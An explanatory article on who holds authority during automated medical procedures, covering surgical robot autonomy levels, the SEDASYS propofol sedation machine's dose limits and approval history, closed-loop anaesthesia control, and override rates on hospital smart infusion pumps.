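# Who decides during an automated medical procedure: clinician preferences, override rights and machine safety limits

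## Preferences, plans, live commands and limits

In an automated medical procedure, a machine carries out some steps of a treatment itself while a clinician supervises. These machines infuse sedatives and anaesthetics, cut bone for artificial joints, remove prostate tissue with a water jet and aim radiation at tumours. When a surgeon uses a scalpel, it is usually clear who decided on a cut, because the surgeon's hand guides the blade. A machine that cuts on its own follows choices that several people made at different times, some of them years before the patient arrived, and those choices can conflict. A surgeon may want to remove more tissue than the software permits, or an anaesthetist may want deeper sedation than the pump allows. Whose choice prevails depends on what kind of choice each person made and whether they had the right to make it.

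### Four kinds of rule

In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts tissue and seals blood vessels with electric current from a generator. Suppose a surgeon is about to remove a small kidney tumour with a da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive. Its instruments inside the patient copy the movements of her hands at a console. She always starts this type of operation with the same cutting mode and strength of effect. This is a preference, meaning a clinician's standing choice about how to do a type of procedure, stored before any particular patient comes to treatment.

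This patient's scan shows the tumour close to the ureter, the tube that drains the kidney, so the clinician sets a lower power before she begins. That setting is part of the plan, the patient-specific instruction that clinicians make from preferences, images and measurements for the machine to carry out. During the operation she presses a pedal to start the current, lifts her foot to stop it, and occasionally turns the effect up or down. Each of these is a live command, an instruction given while the machine is acting.

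The fourth kind of rule is a limit. According to the chapter *Using the Electrosurgical Unit (ESU) with Monopolar and Bipolar Instruments* in Intuitive's *Instruments and Accessories User Manual*, the generator accepts only approved energy settings when used with instruments for the da Vinci SP, a single-incision model. For the surgeon this is a hard limit, one the operator cannot exceed. An operator can exceed a soft limit by confirming the choice after a warning. For example, a generator with a soft limit would warn the surgeon if she chose an unusually high setting, then apply it once she confirmed.

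Labels on real equipment do not always follow these distinctions. The generator also has a "Power Limit" button that lets users cap the maximum power. The person who sets that cap can reset it, so it belongs with the plan despite its name. From power-on until someone adjusts the settings by hand, a Recall button can restore the previous settings, which makes it a crude store of preferences. Live commands can affect more instruments than the surgeon intends. According to the manual, changing the settings of one monopolar instrument (one whose current leaves the body through a pad on the skin) changes the settings of every other monopolar instrument connected.

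An override is a human act that replaces, stops or disregards what the machine is doing or proposing. In electrosurgery, the surgeon can stop the device by lifting a foot off the pedal. Machines that carry out a task without someone holding down a pedal need another way for a person to intervene, and their designers must decide what happens to the unfinished task.

### Who may write each rule

Surgeons and anaesthetists set the preferences, write most of the plan and give most of the live commands. A nurse may enter a setting on the surgeon's instruction, but the surgeon is responsible for the choice. In radiotherapy, a medical physicist works on the plan and checks that the machine delivers it. A hospital committee can write rules that bind every clinician in the hospital, such as the dose ranges stored in the infusion pumps or the list of staff who may use a given robot.

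The manufacturer decides which settings exist and builds in the hard limits, working to technical standards. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) presented the first international standard written for surgical robots, shortly before the standard was published. The regulator decides whether the machine may go on sale and for what use. In the United States that is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the medical societies (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017, *Medical robotics*). Yang and colleagues expected this division to become less clear once robots made medical decisions, and suggested that the FDA might then certify a robot's design while the profession licensed it, much as it licenses a human surgeon.

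The people furthest from the patient generally write the rules that are hardest to change during a procedure. One argument for this is that a tired clinician can make a mistake, while engineers and regulators have tested the machine across a known range. The argument against it is that they cannot see the patient being treated.

### Saved settings on a teleoperated robot

The simplest stored preference is the user profile on a teleoperated robot, which a surgeon steers throughout from a console. According to UCSF's training guide *Intro to Robotic Surgery Simulation*, a surgeon using the da Vinci adjusts the console to fit her body, creates a user ID on the armrest touchpad and saves the settings, which she can change later. *Evaluation of posture in four different robotic surgical systems* also describes settings saved under a username for easy retrieval. Each profile belongs to one surgeon,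 but more than one may share an operation. Intuitive's *Software Update* (2023) gave surgeons ways to name a primary surgeon for a shared case and to change surgeons partway through.

Surgeons also choose how far the instruments travel for a given hand movement, a setting called motion scaling. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* gives a maximum ratio of 5:1, at which moving the hand five centimetres at the console moves the instrument one centimetre in the patient. A filter removes hand tremor faster than 6 Hz (six oscillations a second).

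Such preferences raise few questions of authority because the surgeon makes every movement. If the scaling feels wrong, she notices at once and changes it, and meanwhile the robot makes only movements that her hands have started. Yang and colleagues put motion scaling in the lowest class of autonomy because the output "represents the surgeon's desired motion". In deciding what counts as "desired", the engineers assumed that no surgeon intends a movement faster than the filter allows, but it is hard to imagine a surgeon objecting.

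Intuitive has concluded from this arrangement that legal responsibility lies wholly with the surgeon unless the equipment fails, according to *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues. The paper credits this approach for the fact that only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016 reached trial. That is weak support, since lawsuits end before trial for many reasons, and Intuitive settled a later group of claims about poor staff training.

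### Levels of autonomy and the four functions

In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for grading how much of a procedure a robot does, an idea they borrowed from self-driving cars. At level 0 the robot follows the user's commands. At level 1 it guides or constrains the hand while the human keeps continuous control. At level 2 the human gives discrete commands instead. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews while she watches and intervenes if necessary. A level 3 robot works out strategies for the task, and a human picks one or approves the robot's pick. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, like a trainee operating under a senior surgeon. Level 5 needs no human, and Yang and colleagues called it science fiction at the time.

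*Medical electrical equipment* (2017), technical report TR 60601-4-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, provides a more detailed scheme. It divides any task into four functions: generating options for reaching the goal, selecting one, executing it, and collecting data to monitor the execution. A human, the machine or both together can perform each function. The report offers descriptive, binary and weighted methods for grading the resulting degree of autonomy. It is guidance for manufacturers and imposes no requirements. It also advises against using "automatic" for a degree of autonomy and urges care with "autonomous", which it defines as fully autonomous but which in common speech means having any high degree of autonomy.

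Humans and machines can divide authority differently for each function. A semi-automatic defibrillator reads the heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is due, and a bystander presses the button, so the machine selects and the human executes. These roles are reversed in the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, a research machine for joining soft tissue. In both of the modes that Attanasio and colleagues described, the surgeon defines the outline of the seam and the robot sews. In manual mode the surgeon also chooses each point where the needle enters, whereas in automatic mode the robot's software calculates those points. Switching from manual to automatic mode moves this part of the generating function from the surgeon to the machine and leaves the rest unchanged.

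Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explained in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that the scale from 0 to 5 simplifies this scheme. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) combined the scale and the scheme in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, defining each level by who performs which function.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Executes and monitors |
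|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, without a robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with help from the robot |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the parameters | Surgeon | Robot, for a preprogrammed task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot, from scans and other data | Surgeon, who may revise the proposal | Robot |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot | Robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | Robot, which may ask the surgeon to step in |
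| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot, without prior approval | Robot |

The definitions of the autonomy levels have changed between papers. Yang and colleagues put a robot that chooses one plan and waits for approval at level 3, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 4. Attanasio and colleagues kept the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot, at level 0. Lee and colleagues reserved level 0 for surgery without a robot and counted teleoperation and tremor filtering as assistance, which is level 1.

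### How many machines act on their own

Lee and colleagues also counted the surgical robots at each level, and most later writers use their figures. They screened 37,981 records in FDA databases, covering clearances from January 2015 to December 2023, and found 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, with none higher. The level 2 group includes the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet. Of the three at level 3, one plans and mills bone, one positions needles for prostate biopsy and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Clinical test data accompanied all three, but only 13 of the 42 robots at level 1.

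One researcher did the screening and assessed the reports for the count, drawing partly on manufacturers' websites. The review graded each robot by its most autonomous feature. It left out radiotherapy robots because they require no incision, and so excluded a large group of machines that carry out a plan without anyone operating the controls. No newer count of the same kind seems to have replaced it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a later review, still cites the 49 robots to support the claim that no device at level 4 or 5 has reached clinical use. That overstates the finding, which covers only one country's clearances and one definition of a surgical robot.

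Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) assigned very different grades in *Surgery 4.0*, a position paper from a French initiative on artificial intelligence in surgery. They placed laser eye surgery at level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, then supervises a programmed sequence in which one laser cuts a flap in the cornea and another reshapes the tissue beneath it. They also put robotic bone milling at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. They argued that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", since these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

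The machines behave the same way in both accounts, but the grades differ because the graders looked at different functions. Gumbs and colleagues asked whether a hand or a machine performs the step that alters tissue, and they acknowledged that the autonomy in these cases is programmed rather than learned. Lee and colleagues also asked who generates and selects the plan. An eye laser that runs a sequence on the surgeon's parameters does not generate or select the plan, and under Yang and colleagues' original wording it would fit level 2, a specific task that a human initiates. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* gives that grade to dental robots that drill bone for implants to a preoperative plan. Different authors have therefore graded cutting bone to an approved plan as level 2, 3 or 4, partly because some of the robots also propose the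 plan.

Gumbs and colleagues are right that medicine has for some time accepted machines that cut and burn unaided. But Lee and colleagues' scheme is more useful for working out who decides, because a machine can carry out every step of a treatment without choosing any of them.

Even a well-defined autonomy level leaves out a lot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns that a single label can hide who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who may override the system. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, proposes declaring the failure modes, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor for every automated function. The clearest omission is who can pass or change a robot's limits. Two robots that perform the same task may both be graded level 2, even though the surgeon can pass one robot's limit with a confirmation and only the manufacturer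 can move the other's.

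## SEDASYS: a sedation machine that could refuse its operator

SEDASYS infused propofol, a fast-acting sedative, into patients having an endoscopy. The operator could exceed one of its limits after a warning, but under most of the others had to wait or accept less of the drug. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, built the machine so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate patients with propofol themselves. The FDA approved it in May 2013 for healthy adults and those with only mild disease who were having a colonoscopy or a gastroscopy (an examination of the gullet, stomach and upper bowel).

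The usual alternative to propofol was midazolam, a slower sedative, given with an opioid painkiller. Propofol wears off sooner, but a little too much can take a patient from drowsiness to unconsciousness and stop their breathing. Its American label therefore limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon's case for an exception rested largely on the machine's monitors and dose limits.

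### Doses and limits

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how a team used the machine. A nurse or doctor entered a dose rate in micrograms of propofol per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). From that rate, the patient's weight and the drug's labelling, the software calculated a loading dose, a larger first amount to bring on sedation quickly. The pump gave this dose over three minutes and then ran at the entered rate. For brief discomfort, such as when the endoscope rounds a bend in the bowel, the team could press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 mg/kg.

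The entered rate was the plan, and each later rate change or button press was a live command. FDA described no stored profiles for individual clinicians. The manufacturer made the standing choices, such as the formula for the loading dose and the default oxygen flow of 2 litres a minute, which the clinician could raise to as much as 8.

| What the team wanted to do | Condition | What the team could do if the condition was not met |
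|---|---|---|
| Start the infusion | Rate of at most 75 µg/kg/min | Enter a lower rate |
| Raise the rate | At least 3 minutes since the last increase | Wait |
| Raise the rate | Restrictions that depend on the patient's response to a prompt | Wait for a response, or use a mode in which staff judge it |
| Give an extra dose | At least 90 seconds since the last extra dose | Wait |
| Give an extra dose during a breathing or oxygen alarm | None, but the machine gives a warning | Go ahead |
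| Give any propofol | Oxygen available | Restore the oxygen |

The hard cap of 75 µg/kg/min, which matches the top of the drug label's range for most patients, applies only to the starting rate. For later increases, FDA listed the three-minute lockout and the response test but no ceiling.

In the response test, the patient hears a prompt, feels a handset vibrate and presses a button on it. A patient who stops answering may be more deeply sedated than the team intended, which is a reason not to raise the rate. Some patients cannot do the test because of deafness, severe arthritis or an amputation. For them the team could use "Clinician Response Mode", in which staff judged whether the patient was responsive and answered the prompt themselves. The machine then allowed similar increases, but asked for confirmation of any above 25 µg/kg/min. (FDA's text prints this figure in milligrams, evidently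 a slip.)

### Reducing the drug without being asked

The machine had two grades of alarm. A yellow alarm sounded at early signs of trouble, such as blood oxygen saturation falling to 92%. The pump suspended the infusion, then resumed it at a lower rate once the alarm cleared. A red alarm for apnoea (a pause in breathing) or low oxygen stopped the infusion, and a clinician had to restart it after the alarm cleared.

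Ethicon let the machine cut the dose by itself only for signs that pointed fairly clearly to oversedation. Other red alarms, for abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, fast breathing and high carbon dioxide in the breath, left the infusion running. FDA explained that these signs do not correlate closely with oversedation. Low blood pressure, for instance, may come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting, and reducing the sedative may not be the right treatment. The physician therefore had to examine the patient and decide whether to stop the drug.

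SEDASYS could reduce the dose by itself, but whatever signs it detected, only a human could request an increase. Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues wrote in *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation* (2008) that the machine "cannot initiate an increase in infusion rate" or give any additional dose at any time. After a yellow alarm, it did restart the flow from zero, but only at a rate below the one the clinician had ordered.

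When the patient's oxygen saturation dropped below 96%, SEDASYS raised the oxygen flow to 8 litres a minute. At 88% or less, it raised the flow to 12 litres a minute, which was more than the clinician could set.

There is a good argument for this asymmetry. A patient whose sedative is cut because of a faulty sensor may become uncomfortable, and the nurse can respond, whereas extra sedative might stop the patient's breathing. But the machine will not correct undersedation, so someone has to notice it, and a patient who wakes and moves with an endoscope in the bowel is also at some risk.

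In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, Egan described SEDASYS as a pump and a set of monitors joined by an alarm system that can "interrupt or constrain" delivery. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review article, calls it a closed-loop system. Egan had worked as a paid adviser to Ethicon, but his description is more exact, because the feedback in SEDASYS could only restrict or stop delivery. Later machines raise and lower the dose themselves to reach a target.

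### An 80 kg patient

Suppose a nurse wants to start an 80 kg man on propofol at 90 µg/kg/min for a colonoscopy. The machine accepts at most 75 µg/kg/min, which for him is 6 mg a minute, or 36 ml an hour of 1% propofol (10 mg/ml). The pump gives the loading dose over three minutes and then continues at that rate.

Two minutes later the endoscope reaches a bend and the man groans. The nurse presses the button for an extra dose. The pump delivers extra doses at 450 ml an hour, so the 20 mg (2 ml) dose takes 16 seconds. A minute after her first press he is still uncomfortable and she presses again, but the 90-second lockout has not ended and the pump delivers no extra dose. She can wait about half a minute or ask the gastroenterologist to hold the endoscope still. When the lockout ends, she gives a second dose.

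His breathing then becomes shallow. As his saturation falls below 96%, the oxygen flow rises from 2 to 8 litres a minute. At 92% the yellow alarm sounds and the infusion stops. The nurse lifts his chin, his saturation recovers, and the pump resumes by itself at less than 36 ml an hour. If she thinks the new rate is too low, she has to enter a higher one, subject to the lockout and the response test.

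If the patient's oxygen saturation had kept falling, a red alarm would have stopped the infusion until the operator restarted it. Pambianco and colleagues report that in this situation the machine recommended a lower rate and left it to the team to resume the infusion.

### The extra dose during an alarm

The nurse could also have pressed for another 20 mg while either alarm was sounding. The machine would have warned her and then delivered it. The alarm is therefore a firm stop for the infusion but only a soft limit on extra doses. FDA called it "noteworthy" that only the 90-second lockout blocked an extra dose. Apnoea, low oxygen and failure to answer the prompt did not. If the machine restricted a nurse's request for a higher rate because the patient was unresponsive, she could still give him more propofol with the button.

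One defence of this exception is that alarms can be false and pain can be sudden, so a clinician at the bedside needs a way to act at once. But if the nurse in the example pressed the button at every opportunity, the extra doses alone could reach about 13 mg a minute, roughly twice the highest starting infusion rate. The cap on the starting rate therefore does little to limit the total dose a determined operator can give.

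In the main trial, teams pressed the button to give at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%), and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol given. Egan described the dosing as infusion only, without boluses (single rapid doses), whereas the FDA counted the extra doses as boluses.

### What the trial compared

The FDA based its approval on a trial run at eight centres between March and October 2007. Ethicon randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or to the usual midazolam and opioid. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

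The main measure combined how often, how long and how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. A patient who spent 20 seconds 4 percentage points below 90% would score about 80, and lower scores are better.

| Result | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Gastroscopy, SEDASYS | Gastroscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
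| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with apnoea over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time, minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for gastroscopy (p = 0.315). Two centres had much higher scores than the rest in both groups. The FDA repeated the analysis without them, and the colonoscopy result held.

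These results support the machine as a whole, but they don't show much about its dose limits, because the two groups received different drugs. SEDASYS also raised the oxygen flow automatically when saturation fell, while the trial's rules required only that the other group receive at least 2 litres a minute. Apnoea was about equally common in both groups, so the extra oxygen may explain part of the benefit. To test the limits, Ethicon would have needed a third group that received propofol from a pump without dose limits.

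The limits did not always keep sedation light. Twelve of 496 SEDASYS patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended at least once, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group. Some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, and no SEDASYS patient died or was admitted to hospital. FDA still treated these episodes as the central safety problem.

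One colonoscopy patient left the SEDASYS group because of "high tolerance to propofol", which may mean that the machine's dose limits were too tight to sedate him enough. FDA reported how many extra doses the teams gave but not how many requests the machine refused, so the reported results don't show how often clinicians wanted more propofol than the machine allowed.

Ethicon also had evidence about the machine's own adjustments from an earlier study it sponsored, in which Pambianco and colleagues sedated 48 patients in Virginia and Belgium. Anaesthetists then reviewed more than 21,000 decisions by the software and agreed with every clinically significant one. That is encouraging, but they judged the decisions after the procedures, when it was clear that the patients had come to no serious harm.

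### Sedation without an anaesthetist

The argument over approval was mostly about who should be in the room. In May 2009, FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions. All ten supported requiring one team member to do nothing except watch the machine and keep the patient's airway open. FDA nevertheless rejected the application in a letter dated 26 February 2010 (FDA, 2011). It considered the episodes of deep sedation a reason not to widen the group of people who could give propofol, and Ethicon had not tested its proposed training in a clinical study.

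The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) supported the FDA's rejection of SEDASYS. Its objections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, included a lack of safety data, weaknesses in the monitoring and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last problem would be hard to fix with better dose limits, because a pump that stops giving a drug still cannot open a blocked airway or breathe for a patient who has already had too much.

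Johnson & Johnson and FDA also disagreed about what SEDASYS should be compared with. FDA wanted data from a control group that included anaesthetists, and the company replied that FDA had never raised this before the refusal, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review. Comparing SEDASYS with a nurse giving midazolam tests whether it improves on ordinary sedation without an anaesthetist, but only a comparison with an anaesthetist giving propofol could test whether the machine was an adequate substitute for one.

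Ethicon appealed, and FDA scheduled a hearing before a dispute panel for 14 December 2011. Ethicon dropped the appeal when FDA agreed to review its decision, according to FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011). Regulators in Europe and Canada had already approved the machine in May 2010, three months after the American refusal.

When FDA approved SEDASYS on 3 May 2013, it required special training for the person giving the sedation and restricted the machine to places where an anaesthesia professional was "immediately available". FDA explained that this meant being on site and able to respond to an emergency. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former ASA president, still found the wording unclear. He told Gapinski (2016), a journalist at *Outpatient Surgery* magazine, that it could mean in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the institution.

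FDA ordered two further studies to help it decide whether to lift the restriction. The restriction could stay in place if the first study, with 866 patients, found a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm, or if the second, with 7,430 patients, recorded two rescues by an anaesthesia professional. Both studies tested the supervising team at least as much as the machine. FDA had accepted that the machine could withhold the drug, and it now wanted proof that staff would act when that was not enough.

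### Letting staff take over the response test

On 12 February 2016, the FDA approved a software change that let users select Clinician Response Mode after starting in the automated mode. beudamed's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, a copy of the FDA's record, lists this change alongside changes to how the software handled false readings from the oxygen sensor.

The change moved some authority from the machine to the staff. If a patient dropped the handset or grew tired of pressing the button, the machine could register the missed responses as deep sedation and restrict the next increase. Staff could now switch modes and respond for the patient. But they could also do this when a patient was too deeply sedated to respond, and the safeguard then depended on their judging the patient's condition correctly.

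In the feasibility studies, staff used the clinician mode for only 20 patients, not all of whom had an impairment that ruled out the handset. Ten of the 20 had apnoea, compared with 27 of 76 in the automated mode. The FDA judged the two modes similarly safe, but 20 patients are too few to confirm this.

### Why Ethicon withdrew it

Clinicians had little time to use the new option. In March 2016, Ethicon announced that it was leaving the SEDASYS business to "prioritize our investments" elsewhere (Gapinski, *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). A month earlier, Johnson & Johnson had announced plans to cut about 3,000 jobs in its medical device unit. The machine had reached only a few American hospitals.

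Ethicon denied that safety played any part. It had recalled the machine in May 2015, but the problem was unrelated to dosing. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a journalists' database, attributes the recall to damage to the control unit's plastic from disinfecting methods not in the instructions.

Cost is a better explanation. Using the machine cost $150 to $200 per case, while an anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000, according to a physician Gapinski interviewed. But American hospitals often did not keep the difference, because the provider billed separately and the hospital had to pay for the machine's disposable parts out of its fixed fee for the procedure. SEDASYS was also approved for only a small group of patients. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient. After finding that it added cost and preparation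 time, the hospital reserved it for people who were hard to sedate by the usual method.

Opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) may have contributed to SEDASYS's commercial failure. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, the product failed for lack of demand, and the ASA's opposition was part of the cause. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) reported that the society dropped its opposition once Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures, but suggested that the earlier hostility had probably not helped sales.

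None of these accounts suggests that clinicians gave up SEDASYS because it refused them doses. Doctors in the trial preferred it to their usual drugs, and Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it. Poor sales are therefore weak evidence that the limits were too strict, and also weak evidence that they were safe, since a product can fail commercially whether or not it protects patients. FDA's requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site more plausibly hurt sales, because it made it harder for a hospital to save money by doing without one.

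## Closed-loop anaesthesia: the anaesthetist's target and the pump's limits

Unlike SEDASYS, a closed-loop anaesthesia system can raise a drug's dose by itself as well as lower it. The anaesthetist decides how deep the anaesthesia should be by setting a target, usually a value on a brain-activity monitor. Software then keeps adjusting the dose to hold the patient near that target, within limits that its designers chose.

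### Around the loop

Most of these systems follow the bispectral index (BIS), a number that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity, measured by a sensor on the forehead. It runs from 0, when the monitor detects no activity, to about 100 in someone wide awake. Researchers usually treat 40 to 60 as adequate general anaesthesia.

In *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) describe ACTIVA, a research system they tested at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. A personal computer receives the patient's bispectral index (BIS) and compares it with a target of 50. A BIS of 58, for example, is an error of 8 points and means the anaesthesia is too light. The control algorithm converts this error into a propofol infusion rate, and a syringe pump delivers the drug. When the propofol reaches the brain,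 the BIS changes, and the computer repeats the calculation with the new value.

The loop has two delays, because the monitor averages its readings and propofol takes time to reach its peak effect. A controller that did not account for these delays would keep adding propofol that the patient did not need. The review *Robotic Anesthesia* describes an earlier system, CLADS, whose algorithm accounts for both delays, the distance from the target, and the time since the infusion began.

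Anaesthetists already use a simpler kind of automation, target-controlled infusion, in which they set a target drug concentration in the blood. The pump's software predicts the actual concentration from population data and the patient's weight. OpenAnesthesia's *Target-Controlled Systems and Closed-Loop Systems* contrasts this with a closed loop, where the target is an effect on the patient. If a patient needs unusually little propofol, target-controlled infusion will still aim for the set concentration, while a closed loop will reduce the dose.

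Propofol makes patients unconscious but does little for pain, so anaesthetists usually add an opioid such as remifentanil. Schiavo and colleagues pointed out that there is no reliable measure of pain relief for a controller to follow. ACTIVA therefore links the two drugs by a ratio, which the anaesthetist can adjust between 0.5 and 15 micrograms of remifentanil per milligram of propofol.

An anaesthetist who always aims for a BIS of 50 has a preference. The target and drug ratio she enters for one patient are a plan, and changing either during the operation is a live command. The ACTIVA study fixed the target at 50 and the ratio at 2 for every patient, so it did not test how well the system works when anaesthetists use their own settings.

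### Limits on the calculated dose

ACTIVA's algorithm is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard design in engineering. If *e* is the measured BIS minus the target, a basic PID controller calculates a rate *r* from three terms:

*r* = *K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*d × (rate of change of *e*)

The first term responds to the present error. The second grows while an error persists, and the third responds to how quickly the error is changing. The constants *K*ₚ, *K*ᵢ and *K*d determine how strongly each term counts. A clamp then keeps the delivered rate *u* between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*:

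*u* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *r*))

If the calculated rate is above the upper limit *U*, the pump delivers *U*. The lower limit is often zero, since a pump cannot take drug back out of a patient. After an overshoot, the software can only stop the infusion and wait for the drug to wear off.

In this example with invented settings, a 70 kg woman is having an abdominal operation with a target BIS of 50. She is steady on 6 mg of propofol per kilogram per hour (mg/kg/h), close to the median of 6.2 in the ACTIVA study. The controller can set the rate anywhere from 0 to 10 mg/kg/h. It adds 0.25 mg/kg/h for each point of error, plus 0.05 mg/kg/h per point for every minute that the error lasts, and does not respond to how fast the error is changing. The surgeon then pulls on the bowel and her BIS jumps to 66.

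| Moment | BIS | Response to present error | Accumulated part | Calculated rate | Delivered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 50 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| At the jump | 66 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 minutes later | 66 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 minutes later | 66 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

After five minutes the algorithm calculates 980 mg an hour, but the pump delivers 700 mg, or 70 ml of 1% propofol.

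The clamp can also cause a problem called windup. If the BIS suddenly dropped back to 50, the response to the present error would disappear, but the accumulated part would still be 10, so the pump would stay at its maximum although the patient was on target. Engineers commonly prevent this by freezing the accumulated part while the output is at a limit. In this example, the accumulated part would stay at 6, and the pump would return to 6 mg/kg/h.

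### What the anaesthetist can do at the limit

The anaesthetist needs to know that the pump has reached its maximum delivery rate, because a display of only the target and the current BIS would not show why the gap between them persists. FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends that the interface tell the user when the rate has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected and the target has not been reached.

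The anaesthetist should first check the BIS signal, which electrosurgery and movement can distort, and the drip, because a leak can keep propofol from reaching the patient even with the pump at full rate. If the patient is reacting to pain, more opioid may work better than more propofol. On a system like ACTIVA, raising the remifentanil-to-propofol ratio from 2 to 3 would deliver 50% more remifentanil at the same propofol rate. The anaesthetist can also ask the surgeon to pause.

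Lowering the target would not increase the delivered rate, because the pump is already at its maximum. Raising the target to 60 would cut the error to 6 points. With the accumulated part frozen at 6, the delivered rate would then fall to 7.5 mg/kg/h. The display would look better, but a patient who was already too lightly anaesthetised would get less drug.

The remaining option is to leave automatic mode and give propofol by hand. Daniel Cole, president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, argued in Asian Hospital and Healthcare Management's *Closing the Loop on Perioperative Safety* that this override must be instant and unambiguous, since any delay puts the patient at risk. "Automation redistributes work; it does not redistribute responsibility," he wrote. That is a strong reason to let the anaesthetist take over. When she does, the controller's clamp no longer applies, but the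 pump may have limits of its own.

### The hospital's drug library

Many hospital infusion pumps hold a drug library, a list of drugs with standard concentrations and dose limits. Pharmacists usually maintain it, and a committee that includes doctors and nurses approves changes. The hospital then sends the new version to its pumps, often over a wireless network, so a pump that has been out of range may still use an old one.

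A drug library normally has separate profiles for different parts of the hospital. An operating-theatre profile can allow propofol at the rates needed for general anaesthesia because an anaesthetist is watching the patient. A ward profile may set much lower limits or leave propofol out, so a request accepted in theatre can be rejected on the ward.

Staff can set a pump's limits with some care before it goes into use. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal intensive care unit where researchers calculated upper soft limits from a formula. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, in 226 test cases. Some cases used 2, 5 or 10 times the intended rate, errors that staff had reported in practice.

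Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, measured how often clinicians accept such limits. They analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The data came from a single type of pump, and all the researchers worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Share overridden |
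|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large single change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Overall, clinicians overrode 96.4% of the alerts that they could override. This doesn't show that the clinicians were usually wrong, because a nurse who deliberately doubles a rate will trigger a rate-change alert and correctly confirm it. But someone who confirms nearly every alert may stop reading them. The data did not include the drugs or the reasons for overriding, so Souza and colleagues could not tell sensible overrides from careless ones.

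Hard limits look more useful. They accounted for 68% of the study's "good catches", the alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump, but partly because the study counted every hard-limit alert as one. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times in three years. Reviewers examined only 20 of these attempts and judged that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five may have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly.

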